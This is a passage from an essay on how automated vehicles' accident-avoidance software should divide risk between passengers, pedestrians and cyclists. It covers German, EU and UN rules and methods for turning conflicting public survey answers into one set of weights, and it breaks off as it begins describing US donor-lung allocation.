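It is largest when x is 6, halfway between 4 and 8. The passengers then bear 6 units and the pedestrians 4. The deal removes 4 units of risk in total, 2 for each side.

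Now suppose the passengers' burden without a deal falls to 6, perhaps because carmakers fit better airbags. The deal still leaves 10 units to divide, so the saving shrinks to 2 units and each side bears 5. The pedestrians now bear a quarter more risk, although nobody has changed their mind about how much a pedestrian's life matters.

| Situation | Passengers, no deal | Pedestrians, no deal | Passengers, with deal | Pedestrians, with deal |
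|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Better airbags | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Heavier cars | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, carmakers have made the cars heavier, which protects passengers and endangers everyone else. Passengers get their best terms here because pedestrians have more to lose if the talks fail.

Opinions about whose safety matters more may have no effect on the deal. Suppose everyone agrees that a unit of risk is twice as bad for a pedestrian as for a passenger. Counting the pedestrians' gain double also doubles the product of the two groups' gains for every possible deal, so the best deal stays the same. A planner that gave pedestrians a weight of 2 and could move risk freely between the groups would instead put all 10 units on the passengers.

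Moral views can still affect the terms by changing what happens without a deal. If failed talks would lead voters to make the government ban the cars, the carmakers would have more to lose and would have to offer the pedestrians more. Real negotiations involve more than two parties, who rarely know the risks this precisely. But the example shows why a regulator shouldn't treat negotiated terms as a direct measure of what a society values.

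### Germany's ethics commission

The German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which first met in September 2016. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), lists 14 members, including the chairman, Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The others included a member of Daimler's board, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, an auxiliary bishop, and professors of law, philosophy and engineering. None of the 14 represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists, and only one was a woman.

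The commission was partly a negotiation. Its members had to agree on a text, and several came from organisations with a lot at stake, though they worked independently and did not formally bargain for their employers.

They agreed on 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means killing one person to save several others. But it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

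The last two parts of the rule seem to conflict, and the commission's explanation only partly reconciles them. The commission started from a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. It thought programming a car was different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. It therefore thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

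Almost no rule could meet that condition. In the imaginary town where everyone walks and rides equally, cars that save the greater number lower everyone's risk. But in a real town, some people ride all day and hardly ever walk. If the cars sometimes sacrificed one passenger to save ten pedestrians, these people could face more risk than before. The rule might therefore fail even if the commission had asked only that nobody be worse off.

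The members could not agree on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only open question is how many will survive. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them, but they called for further study.

The commission also left room for disagreement about passengers. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over the cliff. The commission held that nobody may require a car's user to sacrifice his own life, so protecting him does not automatically come second. But under Rule 9, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. Members could cite the first principle for staying on the road or the second for sparing the children, so they could all sign the report without settling what an engineer should program.

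The commission gave manufacturers a clearer answer on liability. In its view, it is always wrong for an automated vehicle to kill someone, but it compared such a death to one caused by a faulty airbag. A manufacturer faces no special liability if it has done everything people could reasonably expect to make the system safe.

### From recommendations to law

The rules had no legal force of their own. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted a plan on 23 August 2017 to implement them.

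Germany then passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. As Hölzer summarises it, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system must meet three requirements:

- It must avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

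The law therefore includes the ban the ethics commission agreed on, but these requirements don't settle whether the number of lives at stake should matter or whether passengers should take priority over people outside.

Much of the bargaining over the law concerned other things. The carmakers' association commented on the draft in *Stellungnahme Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (VDA, 2021). A Bundestag paper lists amendments that would have given the federal vehicle authority a part in approving the areas where driverless vehicles may operate, instead of leaving this to the German states. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, was still pressing for easier approvals in February 2026. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (Bitkom, 2026) proposes that an operator who extends a service to neighbouring streets should not need what amounts to a new permit each time, and that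 in the long run a single operating permit should cover the whole EU.

The EU went further than Germany on the protection of people outside the vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what a manufacturer must show to get approval for a fully automated vehicle. The Commission adopted it with the support of a committee of member-state representatives. When the system can't avoid putting one life or another at risk, it may not use "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It also may not give the protection of people inside the vehicle priority over that of people outside, and it should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

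The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group, objected that the draft's approval tests mostly examined how the vehicle behaved towards other vehicles, although the rules would also cover city streets with pedestrians and cyclists. With few tests involving people outside the vehicle, regulators would have little evidence that a promise to protect them was being kept.

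The regulation initially had a limited effect, because manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type in the EU per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit with cars that park themselves. It leaves the rules on weighting unchanged. It also requires these cars, which may not exceed 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with anyone who crosses their path. At that speed, a car can usually just stop, so the Commission did not have to decide whose safety comes first.

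In 2020, a group of experts chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon also advised the European Commission on how to divide risk. It recommended that automated vehicles should help correct inequalities in how vulnerable different road users are. This advice was not binding, but it comes closer to setting a weight than a ban does, because it implies some extra protection for cyclists and pedestrians.

Governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles at the United Nations, and many countries then apply those rules. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. Hölzer lists three conditions such a car must meet before swerving to avoid a crash. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, which rules out the classic trolley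 manoeuvre of steering into one person to spare several. It also must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Britain has begun with a general standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, and to consult road safety groups and organisations that represent the industry and road users. The principles must aim for the "careful and competent" standard that participants discussed in the workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. That standard leaves open how a vehicle should divide the remaining risk.

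### Which weights do the rules allow?

The table compares the main European texts. The last column shows which weights for a person outside the vehicle seem compatible with each text, if a passenger has a weight of 1.

| Text | Personal characteristics | Status in late 2026 | Weight on a person outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | no distinctions in unavoidable accidents | advice | unclear |
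| German law, 2021 | no weighting between lives | in force | not specified |
| EU regulation, 2022 | no weighting between lives | in force, amended in March 2026 | 1 or more |
| UN Regulation 157 | no rule among the three conditions | in force for lane-keeping systems | no number, but no swerving into anyone |

The EU regulation is the most informative of these, but it still leaves manufacturers a wide choice. In the earlier example with a cyclist and a car's occupant, the planner chose one manoeuvre if the cyclist's weight was 1.2 and the other if it was 2. Both weights satisfy the rule that people outside the car must not be given lower priority than its occupants, so two manufacturers could make opposite choices and both comply.

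The ban on personal characteristics may also cover less than it seems to. The European Commission placed it among the requirements for emergencies. For normal driving, the Commission requires the vehicle to keep appropriate distances and give human life the highest priority, but does not repeat the ban or the rule about people outside. On a literal reading, a manufacturer could choose lane positions that slightly favour its own passengers. A court might well read the rules more broadly, and other laws against discrimination could apply. But vehicles distribute risk every day through their lane positions and following distances, so it is strange that the clearest rules apply only to emergencies.

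Another difficulty is that vulnerability can depend on personal characteristics. Elsewhere in the regulation, the Commission uses "vulnerable road users" to mean groups such as pedestrians and cyclists. If vulnerability has the same meaning in the emergency rules, it doesn't conflict with the ban. If it also includes an old person's brittle bones, a planner might have to consider age when estimating injuries but ignore it when weighting lives, and the regulation doesn't explain how to do both.

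Equal weights also don't guarantee equal treatment, because the vehicle has to detect people first. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small figures less reliably, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that software can perform worse for groups that rarely appear in its training data. A car that detects a child half a second later than an adult may endanger the child more, even if its cost function weights them equally. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this inequality is acceptable, which a ban on weighting doesn't settle.

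The regulation's overall safety standard has a similar gap. A vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle. Suppose human driving puts 8 units of risk on occupants and 6 on pedestrians, while an automated vehicle puts 3 on occupants and 8 on pedestrians. The total falls from 14 to 11, so the automated vehicle would seem to pass, although it is more dangerous for pedestrians. Manufacturers also define the criteria for acceptable risk, though they must consider accident data and the performance of careful drivers. An approval authority could close the gap by checking each group's risk separately.

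UN Regulation 157 is ambiguous in the same way. If swerving would lower a pedestrian's risk by 5 units and raise the occupant's by 1, it is safer for the two people together but more dangerous for the occupant. The phrase "at least as safe" could refer to their combined risk or to each person's.

### Age and numbers in the rules and the surveys

When the Moral Machine's results came out, Leventhal (2018) reported in *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* that they conflicted with the German commission's ban on using personal features. They do conflict on age, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat young and old equally when given that option. The ban matches majority opinion on sex, fitness and status, and perhaps on age.

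There is also a legal argument for ignoring age. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair propose using human rights as a tie-breaker when public opinion and ethical theories don't give a clear answer. Since most jurisdictions restrict age discrimination, the tie-breaker favours treating all ages equally. Paulo and Kirchmair trust human rights partly because countries agreed on them through a long and difficult process, so their proposal in effect uses the results of one negotiation to settle another. Hölzer doubts that this adds a new moral reason, because the ban on discrimination may repeat a principle from the ethical theories already consulted. But governments still have a practical reason to follow human rights, since courts may strike down a rule that violates them.

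The rules and the surveys differ more on whether to save the greater number of people. People's preference for saving more lives is one of the strongest that researchers have found, but the German commission reached no consensus on this question. The EU regulation requires vehicles to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but doesn't specify whether a car may endanger one person to save several.

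The size of the public majority is in dispute. According to Paulo and colleagues, 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to save more lives, and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer, citing the study's supplementary data, thinks the book by Paulo and Kirchmair has these two figures the wrong way round. Paulo and colleagues' reading seems more likely, because support for equal treatment would then have fallen from 39.7% in the first study to 17.9%, which fits the drop that Awad and colleagues reported. On Hölzer's reading, it would have doubled. The figure is still worth checking against the data before relying on it.

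German lawyers have a reason to resist the majority. Under their criminal law, someone who kills another person to save his own life in an emergency may escape punishment, but the killing remains unlawful. Paulo and colleagues argue that this makes a poor model for software. On the stricter view, only the person whose own life is at stake can use this excuse, so a programmer could not. If a car could save one of two people by steering into the other, and would otherwise kill both, obeying the law would mean letting both die. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the state's duty to protect life, which the European Court of Human Rights recognises, might require it to save one of them.

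This argument is convincing when everyone will otherwise die, because steering leaves one more person alive and doesn't take away anyone's chance of survival. It doesn't show that a car may steer into someone who was safe. Most of the survey questions combine the two situations, so lawmakers can't use the large majorities in the answers to decide when a car may steer into someone.

### What the professionals disagree about

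*Public values in the socio-technical construction of autonomous vehicle futures* (2023) draws on interviews in Israel with 20 professionals who help prepare rules for autonomous vehicles. They came from government, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. The researchers identified 16 values in the interviews and mapped how often people raised each one and how much they agreed about it.

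| | Much agreement or little dispute | Much disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Often raised | safety, economic growth, innovation | efficiency, governance, cooperation between sectors |
| Seldom raised | transparency, democracy, privacy, the environment | fairness between places and social groups, balance of power, freedom of choice |

Almost everyone put safety first, but they mostly discussed it as a total, such as the number of deaths automated vehicles could prevent each year. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how much weight they would give a cyclist. A carmaker and a cyclists' association can both demand safe vehicles and have different people in mind.

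The disputes about efficiency were often about facts. Some interviewees expected shared automated cars to relieve congestion, while one had calculated that they could never carry as many people as Tel Aviv's buses. Several said that opinions had converged as new research came out. The disagreement over governance was more about power. A city official complained that the vehicles would affect the big cities first, but cities had no authority to regulate them. Another interviewee said that no politician had an incentive to change the taxi rules, because 20,000 drivers' jobs depended on them.

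Fairness got much less attention. A respondent from a non-governmental organisation said that transport debates centred on car owners, although over 40% of people in Tel Aviv had no access to a car. A government official said that most companies wanted to test ordinary five-seat cars because the people who develop and fund the vehicles drive cars themselves and don't dream of an automated bus. If such companies make the proposals, the other parties will spend their time arguing about the details of private cars.

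Tel Aviv's experience with electric scooters suggests how neglected interests can get on to the agenda. Operators had set their scooters to stop working at the edge of some poorer neighbourhoods because they feared theft and damage. The city banned the practice, and officials now cite it as a warning for automated vehicles. But officials discovered the problem only once the scooters were in use. If automated vehicles passed pedestrians slightly too closely in some neighbourhoods, that would be much harder to notice than scooters switching off.

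Twenty interviews in one country can't show how common these views are elsewhere, and the researchers didn't watch the professionals negotiate. The study does suggest that negotiators may neglect how risk is divided even when nobody is trying to hide it.

The paper argues that negotiators shouldn't always aim for consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minorities. It discusses a weaker kind of agreement, in which parties accept one another's values as legitimate without agreeing on which should come first. The German commission's passages on passengers read like such an agreement. This kind of agreement can keep people talking, but it's no use to a planner, which needs the values ranked.

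### Missing parties and enforceable rules

In Nash's model, a party can refuse any deal that leaves it worse off, but people left out of the negotiation can't. If the passengers in the example could set the terms alone, they could leave the pedestrians with all 10 units of risk, even though the pedestrians would bear only 6 without a deal. A ministry can represent the people left out, but it may also want to attract carmakers to the country.

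Bonnefon made a related complaint about the German commission. Paulo and colleagues quote him as saying that there was nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but that it was unfortunate citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed". Those disagreements are a good place to consult the public. For example, a ministry could put the commission's open question about numbers to a citizens' panel and have the negotiators explain publicly why they accept or reject the answer.

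Despite these faults, negotiated rules have a large advantage over survey results, even those based on 40 million responses, because authorities can enforce the rules and people can contest them. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. An approval authority can refuse a vehicle that doesn't comply, and the manufacturer can challenge the refusal. People who disagree with the rule know which institution adopted it and can campaign to change it, as Bitkom and ETSC have tried to do.

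Negotiators also know things that survey respondents don't. Volkswagen's head of research could tell the ethics commission what a car can detect, and a criminal lawyer could explain what a court would do after a death. Such knowledge can shape a compromise, as it did when the commission decided that cars should damage property rather than injure people. Members realised that hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill and other damage could cut off a city's electricity. They adopted the rule anyway because software could follow it and it would prevent injuries in most cases.

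But an authority can enforce only what the law specifies. It can reject a planner that gives women more weight than men, because the rule is clear and inspectors can look for the weight in the software. If the law requires only that a cyclist's weight be at least 1, however, the authority can't reject a weight of 1.2 for being too low. A cyclist who wanted to challenge that number would also struggle to find evidence. Under the EU regulation, vehicles must record the start of an emergency manoeuvre and any collision they detect, but they need to store a lane change only if it happens within 30 seconds before such an event. A car could repeatedly pass cyclists a little too closely, without hitting anyone, and leave no record.

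## Combining conflicting answers into one set of weights

The EU regulation seems to let a manufacturer give a cyclist any weight of 1 or more. If a regulator asks the public to choose the weight, people will give different answers, but every car of the same model has to run on one cost function. The regulator therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns those answers into one set of weights.

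Suppose 60 out of 100 people want a cyclist to have a weight of 1, and the other 40 want a weight of 3. The median is 1 and the mean is 1.8. In the earlier example with a cyclist and a car's occupant, the planner switched manoeuvres at a weight of 1.5, so it would protect the cyclist under the mean but not under the median. If the 40 had wanted an even higher weight, the mean would rise but the median would still be 1. Choosing between them is a moral decision, because the answers don't show whether the strength of a minority's view should count.

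The arithmetic mean can also depend on how researchers record the answers. Suppose one person thinks a cyclist's death is as bad as four occupants' deaths, and another thinks an occupant's death is as bad as four cyclists' deaths. If the researchers record a cyclist's weight relative to an occupant's, the answers are 4 and 0.25, and the mean of 2.125 favours the cyclist. If they record an occupant's weight relative to a cyclist's, the mean is still 2.125 but favours the occupant. The geometric mean (the square root of 4 × 0.25) avoids this problem because it is 1 either way.

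### Majority votes and medians

The simplest rule is a majority vote on each case. When only one weight is in dispute, this gives the same result as using the median weight. Each voter wants the car to protect the cyclist if their own weight for cyclists is above the turning point, so a majority wants this if the median weight is above it. The regulator can therefore put the median weight into the software instead of holding votes.

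This breaks down when there are several weights. Suppose a car must endanger a pedestrian, a cyclist or its occupant, and three equal groups rank these options differently:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least bad | occupant | cyclist | pedestrian |
| Middle | cyclist | pedestrian | occupant |
| Worst | pedestrian | occupant | cyclist |

Two-thirds of voters would rather endanger the occupant than the cyclist, two-thirds would rather endanger the cyclist than the pedestrian, and two-thirds would rather endanger the pedestrian than the occupant. So whomever the car endangers, two-thirds would prefer that it endanger someone else. The regulator could take the median of each weight separately, but might end up with a combination that nobody wanted.

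Majority votes can also shut out a large minority permanently. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) points out that if 51% of voters agree on every case, they decide all of them.

### Letting models of people vote

A car can't poll the public in an emergency, but researchers can build a model of each person's preferences in advance and let the models vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from Moral Machine data. It has four steps:

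1. **Collect choices.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 visitors to the website.
2. **Fit a model to each voter.** They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 kinds of character. A computer then looked for the 23 weights that best explained each voter's choices.
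3. **Average the models.** They took the mean of each weight across all 1.3 million voters.
4. **Apply the result to new cases.** The car multiplies each option's features by the average weights, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total.

The model in the second step works much like the logit model. If outcome x scores d higher than outcome z under a voter's weights, the voter chooses x with probability Φ(d), the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d. The probability is 84% when d is 1 and 98% when d is 2.

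Noothigattu and colleagues would use the system only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't determine what to do. They average the models in advance because a car may have only a split second to choose, too little time to consult a million models.

### What the theorems guarantee

Different voting rules often choose different winners from the same votes, so Noothigattu and colleagues had to show that their result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of rule. They proved that the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality voting and the Borda rule.

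They also proved that, in their setting, removing losing options never changes the winner under the Borda rule, which isn't true of the rule in general. Suppose half the voters rank five manoeuvres in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. If first place earns 4 points, second place 3 and so on, x beats y by 6 to 5. If the planner discards u and v, first place earns 2 points and y beats x by 3 to 2. A planner that generates many candidate paths would behave erratically if discarding bad ones could change its choice between the good ones.

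Both theorems assume that a single model describes the whole society. In that model, each option has a typical score, and voters' scores differ from it only by independent random amounts with the same spread. Disagreement is then only random variation around a shared opinion. This poorly describes a society divided into groups, so the theorems apply only after averaging has merged the groups into one imaginary voter.

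Averaging voters' models into one can change which option wins. Suppose option A scores 1 higher than option B in the models of 60% of voters, and B scores 2 higher than A in the models of the other 40%. By the formula, the larger group would choose A 84% of the time and the smaller group 2% of the time, so A would get about 51% of the votes. But A's average lead is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the car would choose B.

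The smaller group wins here because its weights are larger. In models like this, larger weights can just mean that a person answered more consistently, so averaging gives consistent people more influence. One could argue that they deserve it because they have thought harder or care more, but the regulator should decide whether to accept that argument. Rescaling each voter's weights to the same overall size before averaging would remove this advantage.

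*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach to other definitions of a better option, including one based on majority preference, and finds that the same option wins. It leaves open how to stop voters from manipulating the result.

### How well do the models represent the voters?

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model made the same choice as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for that vote, but this agreement doesn't show that the individual models are accurate.

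The models of individual voters may well be inaccurate. In simulations with 20 features, where the researchers knew each voter's true weights, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the right choice in 74.6% of cases, rising to 88.2% with 100 comparisons. Visitors to the Moral Machine made only about 14 comparisons each, and the models have 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would fit one visitor's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the models. Combining them works for random errors, but not for errors people share because they are misinformed in the same way.

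One solution is to ask more questions. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants compared up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Another is to use other people's answers to help fit each person's model. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) starts from the norms of a person's group and adjusts them to fit the person's own answers. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, this improves predictions. But when someone has given few answers, the model will make them look more typical than they are, so a minority's views may be partly lost before anyone combines the models.

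### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied averaging in a simple society with two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and the two groups' lists of weights have the same overall size. The researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure the groups' disagreement by the angle between the two arrows.

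For example, suppose 60% of people care only about how many people die, and 40% care only about whether the victims were obeying the law. If the first weight runs along one axis and the second along another, the two arrows are at right angles:

- majority: (1, 0)
- minority: (0, 1)
- average: 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

The average points 33.7° away from the majority's arrow, because the tangent of that angle is 0.4/0.6. Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between the car's options point in every direction equally often. Two arrows then give different choices in a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The two groups' arrows are 90° apart, so the groups disagree in half of all cases. The average gives a different choice from the majority's in 33.7/180 of all cases, and that choice is always the minority's. The minority therefore wins 33.7/90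 of the disputed cases, or 37.4%, and the majority wins the other 62.6%.

The table repeats this arithmetic for other angles. The figures follow from the assumptions and don't come from an experiment.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the majority wins | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
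| 180° | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With averaging, the minority always wins less than its 40% share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. But if each case were decided by majority vote, this minority would never win.

The problem may be mild for the weights on harm to road users. Everyone agrees that harming a cyclist, a pedestrian or a passenger is bad, so those weights have the same sign and the angle between two groups' weights can't exceed 90°. Larger angles arise when one group favours something that the other opposes, such as a car that swerves rather than staying on course. Some trade-offs are also far more common than others in real traffic, so the actual shares could be higher or lower than those in the table.

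### How voters can gain by exaggerating

People can also gain by exaggerating if the weights are set by the mean answer. Suppose nine people honestly give cyclists a weight of 1, and a tenth person wants a weight of 2. If she answers 2, the mean is 1.1. If she answers 11, the mean is 2. The median is 1 whatever she answers.

In Feffer and colleagues' model, voters can change the direction of their arrow but not its length. The majority can still always find an answer that moves the average to its true view. In the right-angle example, it would report roughly (0.75, −0.67), pretending to want the car to spare people who break the law. Since 0.6 × −0.67 cancels the minority's 0.4 × 1, only the number of deaths would count. The minority can't respond, because its honest answer already moves the average as far as it can in the minority's direction.

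This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group can do better by changing its answer while the other keeps its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. With a minority of 40%, an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is below about 138°. At 150°, one group or the other would always have a reason to change its answer, so the result would depend on when the organisers stopped collecting answers.

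If a regulator sets each weight to the median of people's answers, no one person can gain by lying, though a group that coordinates its answers may still gain. But in the model with two groups, the majority then wins every dispute, so the minority has no influence even if everyone is honest.

It's unclear how often people would exaggerate in practice. A single visitor to the Moral Machine has almost no effect on the total. Feffer and colleagues also assume that people report their weights directly instead of answering questions about cases. But a motoring club could send a million members advice on how to answer. Organisers can make this harder by inviting a random sample, as they would for a citizens' assembly, and by keeping running totals secret.

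### Random choice and taking turns

Feffer and colleagues also discuss drawing one person at random and using that person's weights for everyone. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then the weights they gave are the ones used. A minority of 40% has a 40% chance of setting the weights.

The drawback is that only one person's answers count. Economists object that the method leaves too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions. If the regulator drew one person for the whole country, that person might think no number of occupants is worth one cyclist. If each car drew a new person for each emergency, the effects would even out over time, but nobody could predict what a particular car would do.

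Chandak and colleagues study rules that achieve a similar balance without a lottery. Under these rules, a group that makes up 40% of voters and always agrees gets its way in about 40% of a series of decisions. In one of them, Sequential Phragmén, the supporters of each winning option share a burden, which adds to what they carry from earlier decisions. The rule picks the option that keeps the largest individual burden as low as possible, so a group that has won often loses some later decisions. If groups of 60% and 40% disagree every time, the larger one wins three of the first five decisions and the smaller one wins two.

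The researchers tested their rules on Moral Machine data by fitting a model to each country's answers and treating the countries as voters. Where the countries disagreed, the rules satisfied them more equally than a single model trained on everyone's answers did. Counting countries as voters gives a small country as much influence as a large one, and the voting rule doesn't determine who should count as a voter.

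Taking turns suits a committee that hires a colleague every year better than it suits a car. If a car protected one cyclist but not another in the same position the next day, it would be hard to explain to the second cyclist's family that it had been a different group's turn to decide. The rules also count all decisions equally, so a minority could win 40% of the decisions and still lose all the important ones.

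A regulator could instead give groups proportional influence over the questions in a regulation. Chandak and colleagues suggest this for coalition governments, whose parties have to agree on a programme. One group's preference might set the minimum gap beside cyclists, and another's might determine whether to count a pedestrian's own responsibility for the danger. Every car would then follow the same policy in every case.

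### Limits that a majority can't override

Legislators already protect some people from the majority by banning weights based on personal characteristics, whatever a survey finds. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for voters to set such limits themselves. Each voter scores the options and states which of them are acceptable. The method then removes the options that society should not consent to, and somebody else chooses among the rest.

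They give three reasons for removing an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they let a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that a large enough share of all the options is better. This share must exceed 1 minus the group's share of the voters. With ten candidate policies, a group with 25% of the voters must prefer more than 75% of them, or at least eight, so it can block the two policies that its members all rank lowest.

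This would have helped the minority in the earlier examples, because a majority could no longer impose the policy the minority found worst. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a policy becomes harder to block as more people accept it. They tested several methods on five datasets, including one on moral decisions, and found that methods that lack a given protection in theory also failed to provide it in practice.

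The veto has drawbacks too. It protects any united minority, including one that objects to equal treatment for people it dislikes, so a government would still need fixed legal bans. The result also depends on who writes the list of options. A group can block only a share of the list, so someone could add several near copies of a harmful policy, and the minority might run out of vetoes before blocking them all.

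### One set of weights or one for each country

Some of the disagreement is between countries, and each government could respond by setting its own weights. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Moral Machine scores for four countries, on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest.

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
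|---|---|---|---|---|
| more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These scores show only how countries compare with one another, so engineers couldn't use them as weights. Japan's 0.00 means that participants from Japan had the weakest preference for saving more people among the countries compared, not that they had none. The scores also come from volunteers.

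If the differences are real, separate weights would leave fewer people dissatisfied. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 70% of people in one want extra weight for cyclists, compared with 30% in the other. Any common policy would satisfy half of the combined population. If each country followed its own majority, 70% would be satisfied. But the other 30% in each country would still live under a policy they didn't want, and a cyclist's protection would change at the border.

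*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the Moral Machine team, suggests that a government in an Eastern country should reconsider guidelines written in Europe before adopting them, and should first run its own survey on a representative sample. This seems right for weights, since a country may reasonably want more caution around cyclists than its neighbour does. The argument is weaker for status or sex, because a ban on discrimination matters most when local opinion is against the people it protects. Countries could agree on common bans and minimum protections and set their own weights within those limits.

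### Experts first, then the public

In the same article, the team proposes a modest role for public opinion. Policymakers could use the public's preferences as a tie-breaker when experts disagree, and could reject preferences they found objectionable as long as they were ready to explain why. The team doesn't want engineers to code the Moral Machine's results into cars.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts with a conflict between values that experts have failed to settle, and their example is the German ethics commission's rule on minimising the number of victims. Researchers write short cases that set the competing values against each other, and experts must approve including a contested factor such as sex. The public then judges the cases, and software turns the judgements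 into a policy that people can read and a rule that a machine can follow.

The software uses inductive logic programming, which learns rules from examples. It starts with a rule so broad that it permits every action, then narrows the rule until it excludes every action that people rejected. In one illustration, a robot reminds a patient to take medicine and the patient refuses. The learned rule is to tell the doctor if the refusal would cause any harm or if the patient would lose a substantial benefit. Rules like this can include thresholds like those many people used when interviewed about kidney patients.

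But people still have to check the rule the software learns. Awad and colleagues tested the software on 16 traffic dilemmas, using made-up answers that followed the policy "Spare legal adults and most children". The rule it learned fitted all 16 cases, but it also included conditions about how many men and women each action would save, although the policy didn't mention sex. Several rules can fit so few cases, and the one it learned would treat men and women differently in other situations.

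The procedure also requires aggregation, because the software needs a single preferred action for each case. If 55% of people want the car to swerve and 45% want it to stay on course, someone first has to turn that split into one answer, and deciding by simple majority would bring back the problem of the permanent minority.

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the public's weights and reach a similar division of labour. They want to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time, and have the car use the public's weights only where those principles don't decide the case. This proposal is more modest than the reflective equilibrium described earlier, in which policymakers also test the public's views against ethical theories.

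When only one weight is in dispute, a regulator can use the median survey answer as long as the law allows it. If the law requires a cyclist to have a weight of at least 1, and the median answer in a good survey is 1.8, the regulator can adopt 1.8. If the median is 0.7, the regulator should set the weight at 1 and explain why it isn't following the public. In either case, it should also publish the mean, because a large gap between the mean and the median often means that a minority has much stronger views than everyone else.

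How much influence the public has under this arrangement depends on who chooses the experts. If a minister appointed only experts who already agreed that passengers should take priority, there would be no tie to break, and nobody would consult the public, including pedestrians.

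## Putting the weights into a working system and checking the results

A regulator that has chosen a weight of 1.8 for cyclists still has to find out how cars behave when they use it. The United States has already done this kind of testing for donor lungs. A committee collected people's priorities in 2020, turned them into weights, simulated the consequences and changed the weights before a new allocation system took effect on 9 March 2023.

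The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for allocating organs, wanted to get rid of sharp geographic boundaries. Under the old rules, lungs went first to compatible patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so a patient 248 miles away came ahead of a sicker one 252 miles away. The new system gives each patient a composite allocation score:

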